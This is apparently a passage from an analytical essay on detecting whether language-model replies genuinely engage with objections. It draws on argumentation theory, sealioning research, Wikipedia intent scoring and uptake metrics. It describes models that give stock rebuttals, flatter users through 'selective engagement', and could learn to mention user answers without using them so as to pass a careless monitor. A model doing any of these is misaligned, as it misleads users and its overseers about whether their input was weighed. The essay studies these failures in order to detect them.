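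People thinking aloud aren't bound by every idea they try out, so it would be unfair to treat each line of a model's transcript as an assertion to the user. Still, a model that says it has verified a step should reopen it only for a reason. When R1 kept returning to points it had just confirmed, its confirmations committed it to very little.

### Rules for responding

The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed an approach called pragma-dialectics. Its ideal is the critical discussion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) describes as a reasonable way to resolve a difference of opinion by testing positions on their merits. Five of their rules bear directly on replies:

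- Parties may not stop each other from putting forward a position or calling one into question.
- Someone who puts forward a position must defend it when asked.
- An attack must address the position that the other party actually put forward.
- A defence must consist of arguments relevant to the position.
- If the defence fails, its author must withdraw the position. If it succeeds, the other party must withdraw their doubt.

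A model blocks a challenge if it declares the matter settled and moves on. It fails in its duty to defend if it sends Reply B. It breaks the relevance rule if it answers the speed-limit objection by praising the appearance of roundabouts.

The rule about accepting the outcome gives readers an especially useful test. On Krabbe's account, someone who concedes every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, must also concede the conclusion or take back a premise. A user might argue that a town can't build a roundabout because its budget is £200,000, the roundabout would cost £500,000, and the town can't build what it can't pay for. If the model accepts all three premises but still says the town can build it, a reader can see the fault without knowing anything about road building.

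These rules don't oblige anyone to answer every objection at length. Aikin and Vollbrecht report the view that people deciding where to dig a well may ignore the suggestion that they are living in a computer simulation. Critics ask how anyone can know that an objection is safe to ignore unless somebody has answered it. A model could reasonably give a short, familiar answer to a familiar objection, as long as it addresses that objection and isn't a stock rebuttal.

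### Forms of straw man

A straw man is an attack on something other than the opponent's real position. It comes in three main forms.

**Distorting the opponent's view.** The user says that the speed limit also changed, and the model replies, "You claim that roundabouts don't work, but many studies show that they do." A reader can check for this by comparing the user's words with the view the model attributes to the user. A restatement can also distort a view by improving it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions concerns that too much charity can be paternalistic. If the model turns a confused objection into a clever one and answers the clever one, it may not have answered the user's objection.

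A model may answer only the weakest version of an opposing view. Suppose the user objects to roundabouts because of the speed limit and because they are ugly, and the model answers only the complaint about looks. A reader can see from the transcript which objection the model skipped, but still has to judge which was stronger. The transcript is much less help when the model answers a whole group, such as "critics of roundabouts", because the model may have picked a foolish critic, and only someone who knows the wider debate can tell.

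**Inventing an opponent.** The model writes that some people want to ban all junctions, and then refutes them. A reader can see that the model names nobody, but would have to search elsewhere to find out whether anyone holds the view. This form matters most in transcripts, where models often raise objections to their own answers and can appear thorough by inventing weak ones and refuting them.

Krabbe adds two subtler cases that a reader can detect from the record alone. In the first, one party keeps attacking a part of an argument that the other has already withdrawn. For example, Peter gives up on the almanac and turns to weather reports, but Olga still asks whether John, who told him about the almanac, is trustworthy. In the second, one party demands proof of something the other merely conceded. If Olga agrees for the sake of argument that the almanac is right, Peter can't then ask her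 to prove it.

All these checks require reading both sides of the exchange. Some straw men work better on onlookers than on the person misrepresented, who knows what they said. A monitor that reads only the model's replies is in the onlooker's position, because it cannot compare those replies with what the other person said.

### How models answer attacks on character

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, used a dialogue game to study what models do when someone attacks them personally. The game treats an argument *A* by a speaker *X* as acceptable only if it passes two tests:

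Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X).

LogicalStatus(A) depends on whether the argument withstands objections to its content. Ethos(X) is 1 if the speaker is credible and 0 if not. A successful attack on the speaker's character sets Ethos(X) to 0, so the product of the two values is 0 however good the argument was.

The game allows three defences. One example, adapted from a 2016 US presidential debate, starts with Donald Trump saying that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president.

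- In a rebuttal, she offers evidence against the accusation, such as her record of official travel.
- In an undercutter, she breaks the link between the accusation and its conclusion, for instance by arguing that a president doesn't need unusual stamina.
- In a counterattack, she calls Trump a corrupt liar. If the audience agrees, his credibility drops to 0 and his accusation fails with it.

The researchers gave five models the attacks from 97 real exchanges in US presidential debates. Each model answered once as a generic debater and once as the candidate, with background from Wikipedia, and the researchers collected five responses per exchange in each condition. A human expert and two language models classified the answers, and the human agreed moderately well with each of the two models (Cohen's kappa of 0.62 and 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

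| | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters (average) | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models in the candidate's role (average) | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. As a generic debater, GPT 4.1 mini counterattacked only 3% of the time, while Gemini 3.0 Pro did so 24% of the time, not far below the politicians' rate.

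Gajewska and colleagues see the shortage of counterattacks as a weakness. They blame safety training, which discourages models from attacking people, and conclude that most of the models can't argue fully in settings where character is a legitimate issue. Safety training is a plausible cause, but they didn't compare any model before and after it.

Presidential candidates are a poor human baseline for genuine inquiry because they are trying to win over an audience. Calling an opponent a liar would help against almost any accusation the opponent made, so the counterattack is often a stock rebuttal. A model that counterattacks less often isn't necessarily worse at responding.

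But the higher share of rebuttals doesn't show that the models responded well either, because the researchers classified the type of move and not how well it fitted the accusation. One of the attacks was Ronald Reagan's joke in 1984 that he wouldn't exploit his opponent's "youth and inexperience". Reagan, who was 73, was deflecting worries about his own age. Gemini 2.5, answering as a generic debater, took the joke literally and defended youth as "fresh energy". It missed Reagan's point, though in this condition it had no biographical information.

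### Designing models around argumentative moves

*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing chatbots to meet the obligations of a critical discussion. It calls such a system a "reasonable parrot", after "stochastic parrots", a critical term for language models that suggests they repeat patterns without understanding them. A reasonable parrot would still do so, but it would also give arguments relevant to the context, provide evidence for its claims and keep the discussion open.

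They begin with an example of what goes wrong. Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT in April 2025 how to convince their parents that they needed a new smartphone. It suggested a strategy and offered to draft a speech. It didn't ask the child's age or reason for wanting the phone, give any counterarguments, or reconsider whether the child needed one. When they asked whether a child should buy a new iPhone, ChatGPT said the answer depended on factors such as maturity and the family's finances.

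The example is less damning than Musi and colleagues suggest, because the child asked for help persuading someone else, and a helper doesn't automatically become the other side in a critical discussion. They acknowledge that the example is anecdotal, but it does show that the wording of a request can determine whether a model examines a claim at all.

Their prototype has four characters. The Socratic parrot questions starting points, the Cynical parrot rebuts, the Eclectic parrot offers alternatives, and the Aristotelian parrot points out fallacies. The researchers described these roles in a prompt and tried it on three models. After the opening questions, the user said that all their friends had new smartphones and that their own was "a bit old".

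Claude 3.7 responded to both of the user's reasons. Its Eclectic parrot asked whether the old phone's performance had declined, and its Aristotelian parrot identified the remark about friends as an appeal to popularity. Llama 3.1 mocked the remark about friends and then asked whether the current phone lacked some feature, which was close to a question it had asked before the user said anything about the phone. A model instructed to challenge people will produce challenges whatever they say, so the right kinds of challenge are weak evidence that its replies depend on what they said. The researchers didn't measure whether the parrots improved anyone's thinking.

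### The case for adversarial argument

John Stuart Mill argued that people understand their own views better when they have to defend them against someone who really disagrees. On this view, the desire to defeat an opponent, which has so far looked like a defect, can be part of cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes arguers as cooperating "precisely by being adversarial".

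The philosopher Trudy Govier argues that all argument is adversarial to some degree. In her view, if I think a claim is correct, I must think that people who deny it are mistaken, and when I argue for it they are in that respect my opponents. She separates this minimal opposition from "ancillary hostility", such as rudeness and misinterpretation, which she considers avoidable.

Phyllis Rooney replies that a person can hold a wrong belief without being anyone's opponent. Janice Moulton worries that an adversarial style affects knowledge as well as manners. She argues that it favours topics with clearly defined opponents, pushes people towards extreme positions and discourages questions about how to frame the issue. Aikin answers that arguers can use opposition to pursue a shared cooperative goal.

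Aikin's answer seems right for exchanges like the one about the roundabout. The user's objection is useful because it attacks the weak point of the model's argument, and a model that agreed with everyone would be no use for testing ideas. Moulton's concern applies to a different failure. The user and the model might argue for an hour about whether crashes fell by 10% or 30% without either asking whether the town could close the junction.

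The dispute does suggest that tone is poor evidence of whether an argument is eristic or genuine inquiry. A sharp reply need not be eristic, and a courteous one such as Reply B need not be genuine inquiry. An argument is eristic when the arguer cares more about winning than about whether the objection is right. Debates that forbid a model to concede impose a similar one-sidedness by design, much as a courtroom does on a lawyer.

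### Markers from the theory

A reader can apply these requirements by listing each side's commitments before and after every reply and comparing the lists. Failing one of the following tests is stronger evidence of simulated engagement than passing it is of genuine inquiry, because a model can imitate the form of a good answer.

- The model defends, weakens or withdraws the claim that the objection put in doubt. Replies B and C fail this test, and the exchange itself is enough to show it.
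- When the model withdraws a premise, it also adjusts whatever depended on that premise or finds new support for it. Checking this may take several more turns, because a model can concede a point and then rely on it again later.
- The model attributes to the other party only what that party said or clearly implied. The reader needs the other party's own words, and for objections credited to unnamed critics, some knowledge of the wider debate.
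- The model commits itself to something specific enough to challenge, such as the 20% fall in Reply A. The reader should check the figure, since a model could make one up.
- The model keeps to the purpose of the conversation or says openly that it is changing it. Judging this requires knowing what the user wanted, which a short excerpt may not reveal.

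## What research on bad-faith online discussion can detect

People can be polite throughout a discussion without taking in anything the other side says. Internet users call one form of this sealioning, which means politely and repeatedly demanding evidence while ignoring the answers. The name comes from a 2014 comic by David Malki, in which a woman says she could do without sea lions and a sea lion overhears her. He asks for evidence of anything a sea lion has done to her, follows her home, and is still asking politely at breakfast.

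The word "sealioning" caught on during Gamergate, a 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Some participants sent death threats, while others flooded the same women with innocent-looking questions. Sealioning is close to simulated engagement because the messages look like one side of a discussion, but the answers don't change what the sender writes next.

### Whether a well-meaning person can sealion

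The philosopher Martha Claeys, in *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (2024), identifies two goals of sealioning. One is to prevent action, since a game developer who spends her day answering questions has no time to develop games. The other is to undermine the target's authority. Answering wears her out and may eventually lead her to contradict herself or lose her temper, but if she refuses, onlookers may conclude that she has no answer.

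Most definitions of sealioning require malice, but Claeys thinks a person can do it with good intentions. She starts from a legal scholar's definition of harassment as unwelcome conduct with the "purpose or effect" of creating a hostile environment. On that definition, conduct can be harassment even if nobody meant any harm.

Her main example is a 2020 Belgian talk show whose host interviewed Sachli Gholamalizad, a Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright. He was friendly and seemed eager to learn, but he asked her several times whether her experiences of racism were real or partly imagined, and kept asking after she had answered in detail and said how tiring such questions were. Claeys holds him responsible because someone preparing a national television interview on the subject should have known more about it. She calls this culpable ignorance, following the philosopher José Medina. If the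 host had asked one such question, listened and moved on, she would not call it harassment.

Claeys also compares the host to Jean-Paul Sartre's waiter, who is so busy playing a waiter that he fails to attend to the people he serves. The host asks the questions a good host generally asks, regardless of who is sitting opposite. A language model's stock rebuttal is more like these questions than like the malice of Gamergate.

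The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, objects that an onlooker learns nothing from hearing someone called a sea lion. The label is an accusation of bad faith, which is usually hard to prove because nobody can see inside another person's head. In his experience, people who post controversial opinions use it to avoid answering polite questions about them. He defends the sea lion in the comic because the woman has in effect wished its species out of existence, but he doesn't defend its visit to her home. Singal thinks people who make public statements should be ready to defend them, but he accepts that they may block someone who becomes too aggressive or pesters them over something trivial, such as disliking a superhero film.

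Claeys's account partly avoids the problem of proof, since an accuser needn't show that the questioner meant harm. But it makes Singal's other worry more serious, because a label that also fits well-meaning people is easier to misuse. To call someone's ignorance culpable, an accuser has to decide what that person should already know, and on a contested subject the two sides may disagree about that.

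Claeys's account holds up best against Singal's criticism where it describes what sea lions do after they get an answer. She writes that sea lions, given clear information, "keep repeating the same or nominally varied questions". Singal mostly complains about people who refuse to answer in the first place. Those people can't point to an answer that the questioner ignored, so it seems fair to require an accuser to produce one.

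### Two exchanges with the same opening

Suppose a road engineer posts online that roundabouts are safer than traffic lights, and somebody replies, "Interesting! Do you have any evidence for that?" A sincere questioner and a sea lion could both send this exact message, so neither a reader nor a program can tell from the text alone which of them wrote it.

In the first exchange, the engineer cites a study of 40 junctions where injuries fell by a third after roundabouts replaced the lights. The questioner asks whether the council had picked those junctions after an unusually bad year, in which case injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The engineer replies that injuries hardly fell at similar junctions that kept their lights. The questioner accepts this and asks whether cyclists benefited too.

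In the second exchange, the engineer cites the same study. The questioner thanks the engineer but says they would still like to see some evidence. The engineer describes the comparison with the other junctions. The questioner replies that they are only trying to learn, and wonders why the engineer is so reluctant to support a simple claim.

The question about a bad year makes sense only because the engineer cited a before-and-after study. If the engineer had cited a computer simulation of traffic, a sincere questioner would have had to ask something else. The second questioner could have sent the same messages whatever the engineer answered. Overlooking one answer could be an accident, but repeated oversights are harder to explain that way.

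Repeating a question isn't always a sign of bad faith. If the engineer had replied only that everybody knows roundabouts are safer, the questioner would have been right to ask again. An onlooker therefore has to judge whether the first reply answered the question.

A clever sea lion can also read every study and find a new fault in each. These questions depend on the answers, just as the lawyer's replies depend on the evidence against the polluting company, but no answer ever settles anything. Claeys quotes a definition of good faith that excludes this behavior, because it requires a person to be willing to change their views in response to some conceivable evidence or argument. This requirement is close to the functional version of genuine inquiry. To test for this willingness, the engineer could ask the questioner what evidence would be enough, supply it if it exists, and see whether the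 demand changes.

### Predicting when a conversation will turn hostile

Computer scientists have looked for early signs that a discussion will turn hostile. *Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018) studied the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles. The researchers used software to find conversations that began civilly and seemed to end in a personal attack, and kept those on which three crowdworkers agreed. They then paired each one with a conversation from the same page that stayed civil, so that a program couldn't predict attacks just by learning which topics make people angry. This gave them 1,270 conversations, half of which turned hostile.

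The program received only the first comment and first reply from each of two conversations and predicted which one would turn hostile. Direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common in conversations that turned hostile, while greetings, thanks and hedges were more common in those that didn't. Using such features, the program was correct 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding toxicity scores from another program raised this to 64.9%. Human volunteers reached 72% on a sample of 100 pairs.

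The study's method is designed to predict rudeness, not to detect bad faith. It would count the thanks and hedges in a sea lion's opening message as signs that the conversation will stay civil. If the target eventually lost patience and insulted the sea lion, the method would record the target as the attacker.

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on predicting personal attacks on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. After each new comment, the models predicted whether an attack would follow. The most accurate, Gemma2 9B, was right about 71.0% of conversations, but it wrongly predicted an attack in 34.2% of those that stayed civil.

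Tran and colleagues also measured whether a model takes back a mistaken alarm when later comments are calmer. They defined

Recovery = CR/N − IR/N,

where CR is the number of conversations in which the model rightly withdrew an alarm, IR the number in which it withdrew one and an attack followed, and N the total number of conversations. Gemma2 9B withdrew alarms rightly in 8.4% of conversations and wrongly in 6.6%, for a score of 1.8 percentage points. The researchers then tested versions of the best models that couldn't take the earlier conversation into account. Accuracy differed by no more than 2.5 points, but the recovery score differed by about 6 and became negative. A program can therefore do almost as well on the usual measure while ignoring most of what people said, and the fault shows up more clearly in how it revises its forecasts.

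*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared Gemma2 9B with nine volunteers, who read ChangeMyView discussions one comment at a time and could raise an alarm at any point. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample. Overall accuracy was similar, but the volunteers missed more of the attacks.

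The volunteers seemed to know when waiting would help. By the model's own estimate, tension fell straight after 61% of the moments when the model raised an alarm, but after only 24% of the moments when people did. Kim and colleagues therefore had a language model write ten possible next replies whenever a conversation looked tense. The new system raises an alarm after comment *k* only if

P(attack | u₁, …, u_k) > T and C ≤ 7,

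where u₁ to u_k are the comments so far, T is the alarm threshold, and C is the number of simulated replies that would bring the estimated risk back down to the threshold or below. If eight or more would do so, the system waits for the next real comment. On the full test set, false alarms fell from 34.3% to 26.7% and accuracy stayed at 70.9%, though the system also caught fewer of the attacks (68.4% instead of 76.1%).

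### Detecting trolls and good-faith mistakes

Research on trolling comes closer to the question of intent. Uyheng and Moffitt (2022), in *Disruptive Trolls and How to Find Them*, define trolling as online interaction intended to harass or disrupt. Their program, TrollHunter, detects it with 89% accuracy from simple language, abusive terms and references to particular people or groups. Although the definition includes intent, these features mostly measure aggressive language, so the program would probably miss sealioning, in which someone asks polite questions in bad faith.

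TrollHunter detected more trolling by Chinese state-sponsored accounts than by Russian ones. Uyheng and Moffitt suggest that Russian campaigns may prefer to infiltrate genuine groups, which requires stealth. If so, more careful deceivers may sometimes get lower scores.

Wikipedia has tried to classify intent more directly. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019) describes a system that gives each edit to an article two scores, one for whether it does damage and one for whether its author acted in good faith. The volunteers who check new edits had asked for the distinction so they could stop vandals but help newcomers who had made honest mistakes. To train the system, other volunteers labelled thousands of edits without seeing who had made them, so it learned to predict how experienced editors judge intent from the edit itself.

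The system's score also depends on who made the edit. When Halfaker and Geiger marked the editor in one example as unregistered, the estimated chance of damage rose from 6.1% to 8.8%. Using information about the editor may improve predictions on average, but two people can then receive different scores for the same change.

The good-faith score's high accuracy largely reflects how rare vandalism is. According to the help page *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, the filter for edits very likely made in good faith is right about 99% of the time. But a filter that called every edit well-intentioned would be right about 97.5% of the time, because only about one edit in 20 on English Wikipedia has problems, and only about half of those are deliberate vandalism. The help page describes the filters for bad faith as less accurate.

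Separating harm from intent also proved difficult. In 2017 the system's designers wanted to show editors the edits that were likely to be damaging but very likely in good faith, so that somebody could help the newcomers who had made them. They found no edits that met both thresholds (Halfak, 2017, *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*). Looser thresholds produced some, so the two scores weren't measuring exactly the same thing, but a damaging edit rarely got a very high score for good faith.

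Aaron Halfaker, who led the project, thought a contributor's record was more revealing. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Studies* quotes him as saying that a run of bad scores probably means a vandal, while a couple of bad scores among many good ones probably means a well-meaning contributor. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, now offers a different kind of model, Revert Risk, as a replacement, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*. Revert Risk predicts whether an edit will need to be undone, which doesn't require guessing what its author wanted.

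### Sorting objections by type

In *Beyond ad hominem attacks* (PLOS ONE, 2025), Shea, Omapang and colleagues studied how people try to stop others from saying something. They coded 6,500 replies to comments on news videos on YouTube and Twitter, and later another 2,004 from CNN's YouTube channel. About 8% of the replies were such objections, which the researchers sorted into seven tactics. Attacks on the person made up 42% of the objections in the first sample and 45% in the second. Objections that a comment was false or illogical made up 23% and 17%.

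The researchers trained each crowdworker to recognise one tactic. Personal attacks were apparently easier to learn to spot than objections about truth or logic. About 82% of the workers assigned to personal attacks passed the qualifying quiz, compared with only 35% of those assigned to objections. Those who passed matched the researchers' labels 88% of the time for personal attacks and 86% for objections.

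The seven tactics describe an objection's form, which reveals little about whether it addresses the comment it replies to. The examples of objections about truth or logic include a reply explaining which past spending a rise in the debt ceiling pays for, and another that reads "Wrong! False. Impossible! Try again." The second could be a reply to almost any comment. The researchers ignored the comments that people were replying to so that their own opinions wouldn't affect the coding. That makes sense for counting tactics, but it removes the evidence needed to tell a stock rebuttal from a specific one.

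### What carries over to language models

A feature of a text is evidence of genuine inquiry only if it appears more often when the inquiry is genuine. Among Wikipedia's editors, thanks and hedges are slightly informative because not everyone bothers with them. But developers train language models to be courteous to everyone. A model will thank a user for a thoughtful point whether or not the point affects its answer, so its politeness is almost no evidence of genuine inquiry. TrollHunter would also be of little use, since a model can ignore everything a user says without writing an abusive word.

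An ignored answer is still good evidence of simulated engagement. Suppose a model asks the user how many lorries pass through a junction each day, and the user says 200. If the model later advises the town to find out how many lorries use the junction, the user's answer had no effect on that advice. The advice would have been sensible if the user hadn't given a number.

There may be an innocent explanation, such as software that removed earlier messages when the conversation grew too long. That would clear a person of bad faith, but simulated engagement doesn't require a motive, so the advice still fails to respond to the user. To work out how to fix the fault, a tester should check whether the user's answer was still in the text the model received.

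The talk-show host is a better human comparison for such a model than a Gamergate troll, because he wasn't hostile and asked the sort of question his role called for. Claeys's observation about repeated questions is easy to apply to a model, since it concerns only what each party said and in what order. Her judgment that the host was to blame is harder to apply, because it depends on what a person in his position should have known.

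Readers can also look for sealioning in a model's exchanges with itself. If R1 asks yet again whether there is another interpretation, without following up on anything its last check found, it resembles the sea lion asking for evidence.

Models may be especially good at imitating the clever sea lion. A model told to challenge everything can respond to each answer with a new, relevant question. Its questions would pass a test of whether they depend on the answers, so a reader should also check whether it ever accepts one. Unlike Gholamalizad, testers can return a model to the same point in a conversation, give it a better or worse answer, and compare what it asks next.

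### The cost of a false accusation

Wrongly accusing people of bad faith can drive them away. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) links Wikipedia's trouble keeping editors partly to harsh treatment of newcomers' mistakes, which became easier with semi-automated tools that let editors quickly delete new changes. Systems that warn when a conversation may derail carry a similar risk. Kim and colleagues warn that unnecessary interventions can disrupt legitimate disagreement and suppress minority views, and they cite an earlier study in which 62% of users of such a system called false alarms a common problem.

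The accusation may harm a model's users, even though the model doesn't suffer from it as a newcomer does. Suppose a model keeps warning that a bridge design is unsafe, and the engineer dismisses the repetition as a habit of the software. If the engineer never dealt with the original warning, the model was right to repeat it, and dismissing it could lead to deaths.

False accusations could also make real failures harder to catch later. If developers trained a model to avoid replies that a careless monitor had flagged, the model might learn to mention every answer without using any of them, as in Reply C.

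Accusers can reduce these risks by quoting the answer they think the other party ignored and asking what was wrong with it. A sincere questioner may point to a gap the accuser missed. A model can invent a gap, but the user can then check whether the gap it names is there.

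## Uptake, or whether a reply depends on what was said

Checking by eye whether a reply uses what the other person said takes time, and readers disagree about borderline cases. Researchers who study teaching have the same difficulty. Good teachers build on what their pupils say, but paying trained observers to look for this is expensive. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to automatically measure uptake, which it defines as the degree to which a reply depends on the particular utterance it answers.

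### Telling the true reply from a random one

A pupil explains that 70 minus 10 is 60, and the teacher asks, "Why did we take away 10?" A reader shown the pupil's remark, this reply and a few replies from other exchanges could probably tell which reply was the teacher's. If the teacher had said "Good, let's carry on", the reader would have to guess.

Demszky and colleagues turn this guessing game into a number. They use Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One distribution covers the replies that might follow this particular utterance, and the other covers replies in general. Their "pointwise" version scores a single reply:

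pJSD(t, s) = ½ [log P(Z = 1 | M = t, s) + E log(1 − P(Z = 1 | M = T′, s))] + log 2.

- *s* is the pupil's utterance, and *t* is the teacher's actual reply.
- *T′* is a random reply that has nothing to do with *s*.
- *M* is the reply that the guesser sees. A fair coin toss, *Z*, decides whether it is the true reply (*Z* = 1) or a random one (*Z* = 0).
- P(Z = 1 | M = t, s) is the probability that the reply is the true one, given the utterance and the words of *t*.
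- *E* is the average over random replies, and log is the natural logarithm, which gives a result in units called nats.

The paper has a minus sign in front of the ½. This must be a mistake, because the minus sign would make the score rise as the true reply became harder to recognise.

To estimate the probabilities, the researchers trained a classifier based on BERT, an early language model, to distinguish real replies from random ones. The training data contained 259,000 real exchanges, plus three random replies for each utterance.

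Suppose true and random replies are equally common, and the classifier gives the true reply a probability of 0.9 and each random reply 0.1. The score is ½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.9) + ln 2, or about 0.59 nats. The highest possible score is ln 2, about 0.69. If the classifier gives every reply 0.5, the score is ½(ln 0.5 + ln 0.5) + ln 2 = 0. A speaker who gives stock replies to everything scores zero, because the replies don't depend on the utterances before them.

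A single stock reply from a normally attentive speaker scores somewhat higher. The classifier gives that reply a probability of 0.5, but it can still reject most random replies because they mention other things. The score is ½(ln 0.5 + ln 0.9) + ln 2, or about 0.29. The random-reply term is the same for every possible reply to a given utterance, so only the first probability affects how those replies rank. In practice, Demszky and colleagues use only the classifier's probability for the true reply as their score. With three random replies for every true one, as in their training data, an ideal classifier would give a stock reply 0.25 instead of 0.5.

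### How well the scores matched expert ratings

The researchers took 2,246 exchanges from American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons. Three raters with experience of teaching and classroom observation judged whether the teacher's uptake in each exchange was low, medium or high. The raters agreed only moderately: the correlation between each rater's scores and the mean of the other two averaged 0.47. The researchers then compared several automatic measures with the raters' average.

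| Measure | Correlation with expert ratings |
|---|---|
| Classifier's score | 0.540 |
| Share of the pupil's words that the teacher repeats | 0.523 |
| Similarity in meaning, matched word by word | 0.518 |
| Similarity in meaning of whole utterances (Sentence-BERT) | 0.390 |
| Longest sequence in common | 0.283 |

Counting repeated words, after removing common ones such as "the", did almost as well as the classifier. Demszky and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is small, and the two confidence intervals mostly overlap. The classifier had a clearer advantage with requests to elaborate, such as asking a pupil what a remark means. These requests may repeat few of the pupil's words.

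In spoken lessons, the classifier's score and the count of repeated words correlated about equally well with ratings of the teaching. But in 4,604 written sessions between a tutor and one student, the classifier's score weakly predicted the student's satisfaction, while repeated words didn't predict it at all. The researchers suggest that repeating a pupil's words helps a whole class hear them, but is unnecessary when both people can read the conversation. A chat with a language model is more like the written tutoring, so counting repeated words may be a poor guide there too.

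In one example from the tutoring data, a student asked whether "mixture" referred to nitrogen, and the tutor replied, "thanks for your question." Students rated this kind of tutoring poorly.

The measure can also miss excellent replies. One pupil pointed out that the teacher had written a one instead of a two, and the teacher admitted it and thanked the pupil. Demszky and colleagues describe this as a rare, deep form of uptake, yet both the classifier and the word count put the reply in the bottom quarter. Accepting a correction takes few words, and many of them would fit any correction. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely at a reply, and doesn't prove that the speaker ignored anything.

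Researchers still use such scores, sometimes with a second check. In *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026), an uptake model helped choose moments from tutoring sessions to show the tutors, and GPT-4 Turbo then filtered out poor choices.

### Which words people echo when they change their minds

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, anyone who changes their mind must explain what persuaded them. In *What Gets Echoed?*, Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 of these explanations and found that 59.8% of the words in an average explanation came from the original post or the persuasive comment. Only 39.0% of the words in the persuasive comments came from the original posts. The comparison is a little unfair, since an explanation has two earlier texts to draw on and a comment has only one.

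The researchers then tried to predict which words people would repeat in an explanation. For content words, the best predictor was whether the word appeared in both the post and the comment. In one example, a person argued that most hit artists were bad musicians, and a commenter replied that people listen to music for different purposes. The explanation included the phrase "music serving different purposes", which combined the subject of the post with the commenter's new idea. Nouns were the easiest content words to predict and adjectives the hardest. The words people repeated most often were either unusually common or unusually rare.

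Even so, the predictions weren't very good. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best score for content words was 0.286, compared with 0.116 for random guessing. All the explanations came from people who had been persuaded, so Atkinson and colleagues can't say whether people who keep their opinions echo fewer words. Their results describe how people write about a change of mind, but don't provide a way to test whether one happened.

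### Stock replies that seem to fit

A reply can seem apt even if its author never saw what it answers. *A Dataset of General-Purpose Rebuttal* (Orbach, Bilu and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM used this in Project Debater, a system that debated people in public. An experienced debater listed claims that come up in many debates and wrote a rebuttal to each, without seeing the topics the researchers would use. After editing, the collection had 55 pairs of claims and rebuttals. For example, if a speaker said that a policy would be good for the economy, the prepared answer was that the economy can't be the only consideration.

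The researchers took speeches that contained one of the claims and asked annotators whether the prepared rebuttal was a plausible response. In 87% of 103 cases, most annotators said it was. The system had to work out which claims a speaker had made, so its choice of rebuttal depended on the speech, though the wording didn't. But this dependence could be slight. Orbach and colleagues found that guessing the most common claims without using the speech identified what speakers had said more accurately than their programs that used it. A judge who asks only whether a rebuttal is plausible will therefore accept many stock rebuttals.

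Comparing a reply with random alternatives is more revealing. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, did this for comments on Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. They defined the specificity of a comment *c* on a post *p* as

Spec(c, p) = J(c, p) − average of J(c, p_r) over ten random posts p_r,

where J is the number of content words that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. If a comment and its post share 3 of 30 such words, J is 0.1. If the comment's average overlap with random posts is 0.02, its specificity is 0.08. This reverses the classroom method, which keeps the utterance fixed and varies the reply. Here the reply stays the same, and the question is whether it would fit just as well under some other post.

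About 65% of the comments had no distinguishing words in common with their post. Yet most of the active agents varied their wording widely between comments, so variety is not evidence of uptake. Only 29% of the comments with no shared words discussed their post's subject in other words, according to a measure based on meaning. Direct replies to other comments shared more words with what they answered, but they made up only 5% of the total. Much of the rest was spam or self-promotion, so the figures are weak evidence of how a model behaves when a user asks it something directly.

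### Scoring the three replies

Reply A in the roundabout example would get a high uptake score. It discusses junctions where only the speed limit changed, and hardly any other objection would lead to that comparison.

Reply B's score depends on where the random replies come from. Suppose the model sends Reply B to 60% of objections about what caused the fall in crashes, and to no others. If one objection in five is about causes, Reply B makes up 12% of all replies. An ideal classifier would then give it a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.12), or about 0.83, of being the real reply, which is a fairly high score. But if the tester draws the random replies only from other objections about causes, Reply B makes up 60% of those too, and the probability drops to 0.5. To catch a stock rebuttal, a tester should compare the reply with replies to similar objections, such as those about a mild winter or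 a new bypass.

Reply C would do well in either comparison. It mentions the speed limit, which few replies to other objections do, so the classifier might give it 0.9, the same score it would give Reply A. The score doesn't indicate whether the 30% figure should have changed.

Earlier research on choosing replies gives good reason to expect this. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) notes that models trained to tell real replies from random ones tend to give high scores to anything that resembles the conversation, and often overlook contradictions and other faults. *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* (2020) copied a sentence from earlier in a conversation into the list of possible next replies, and concluded from the results that BERT's training had taught it to look for a related sentence more than for the next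 one.

Language models do write replies like Reply C. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models posts from a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions and read the responses that took no position. They often found "selective engagement", in which a model discusses only the least controversial part of a post. When one user cited hostile online comments to accuse political groups of hypocrisy, models replied that online discussions can become heated and didn't mention hypocrisy. Other responses restated the user's opinion, which would score very well on a measure of repeated words, and added that the issue was complex.

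Uptake is therefore necessary for a real response but not sufficient. A reply that doesn't depend on the objection can't answer it, but a reply can take its vocabulary from the objection and leave the conclusion unchanged.

### The substitution test

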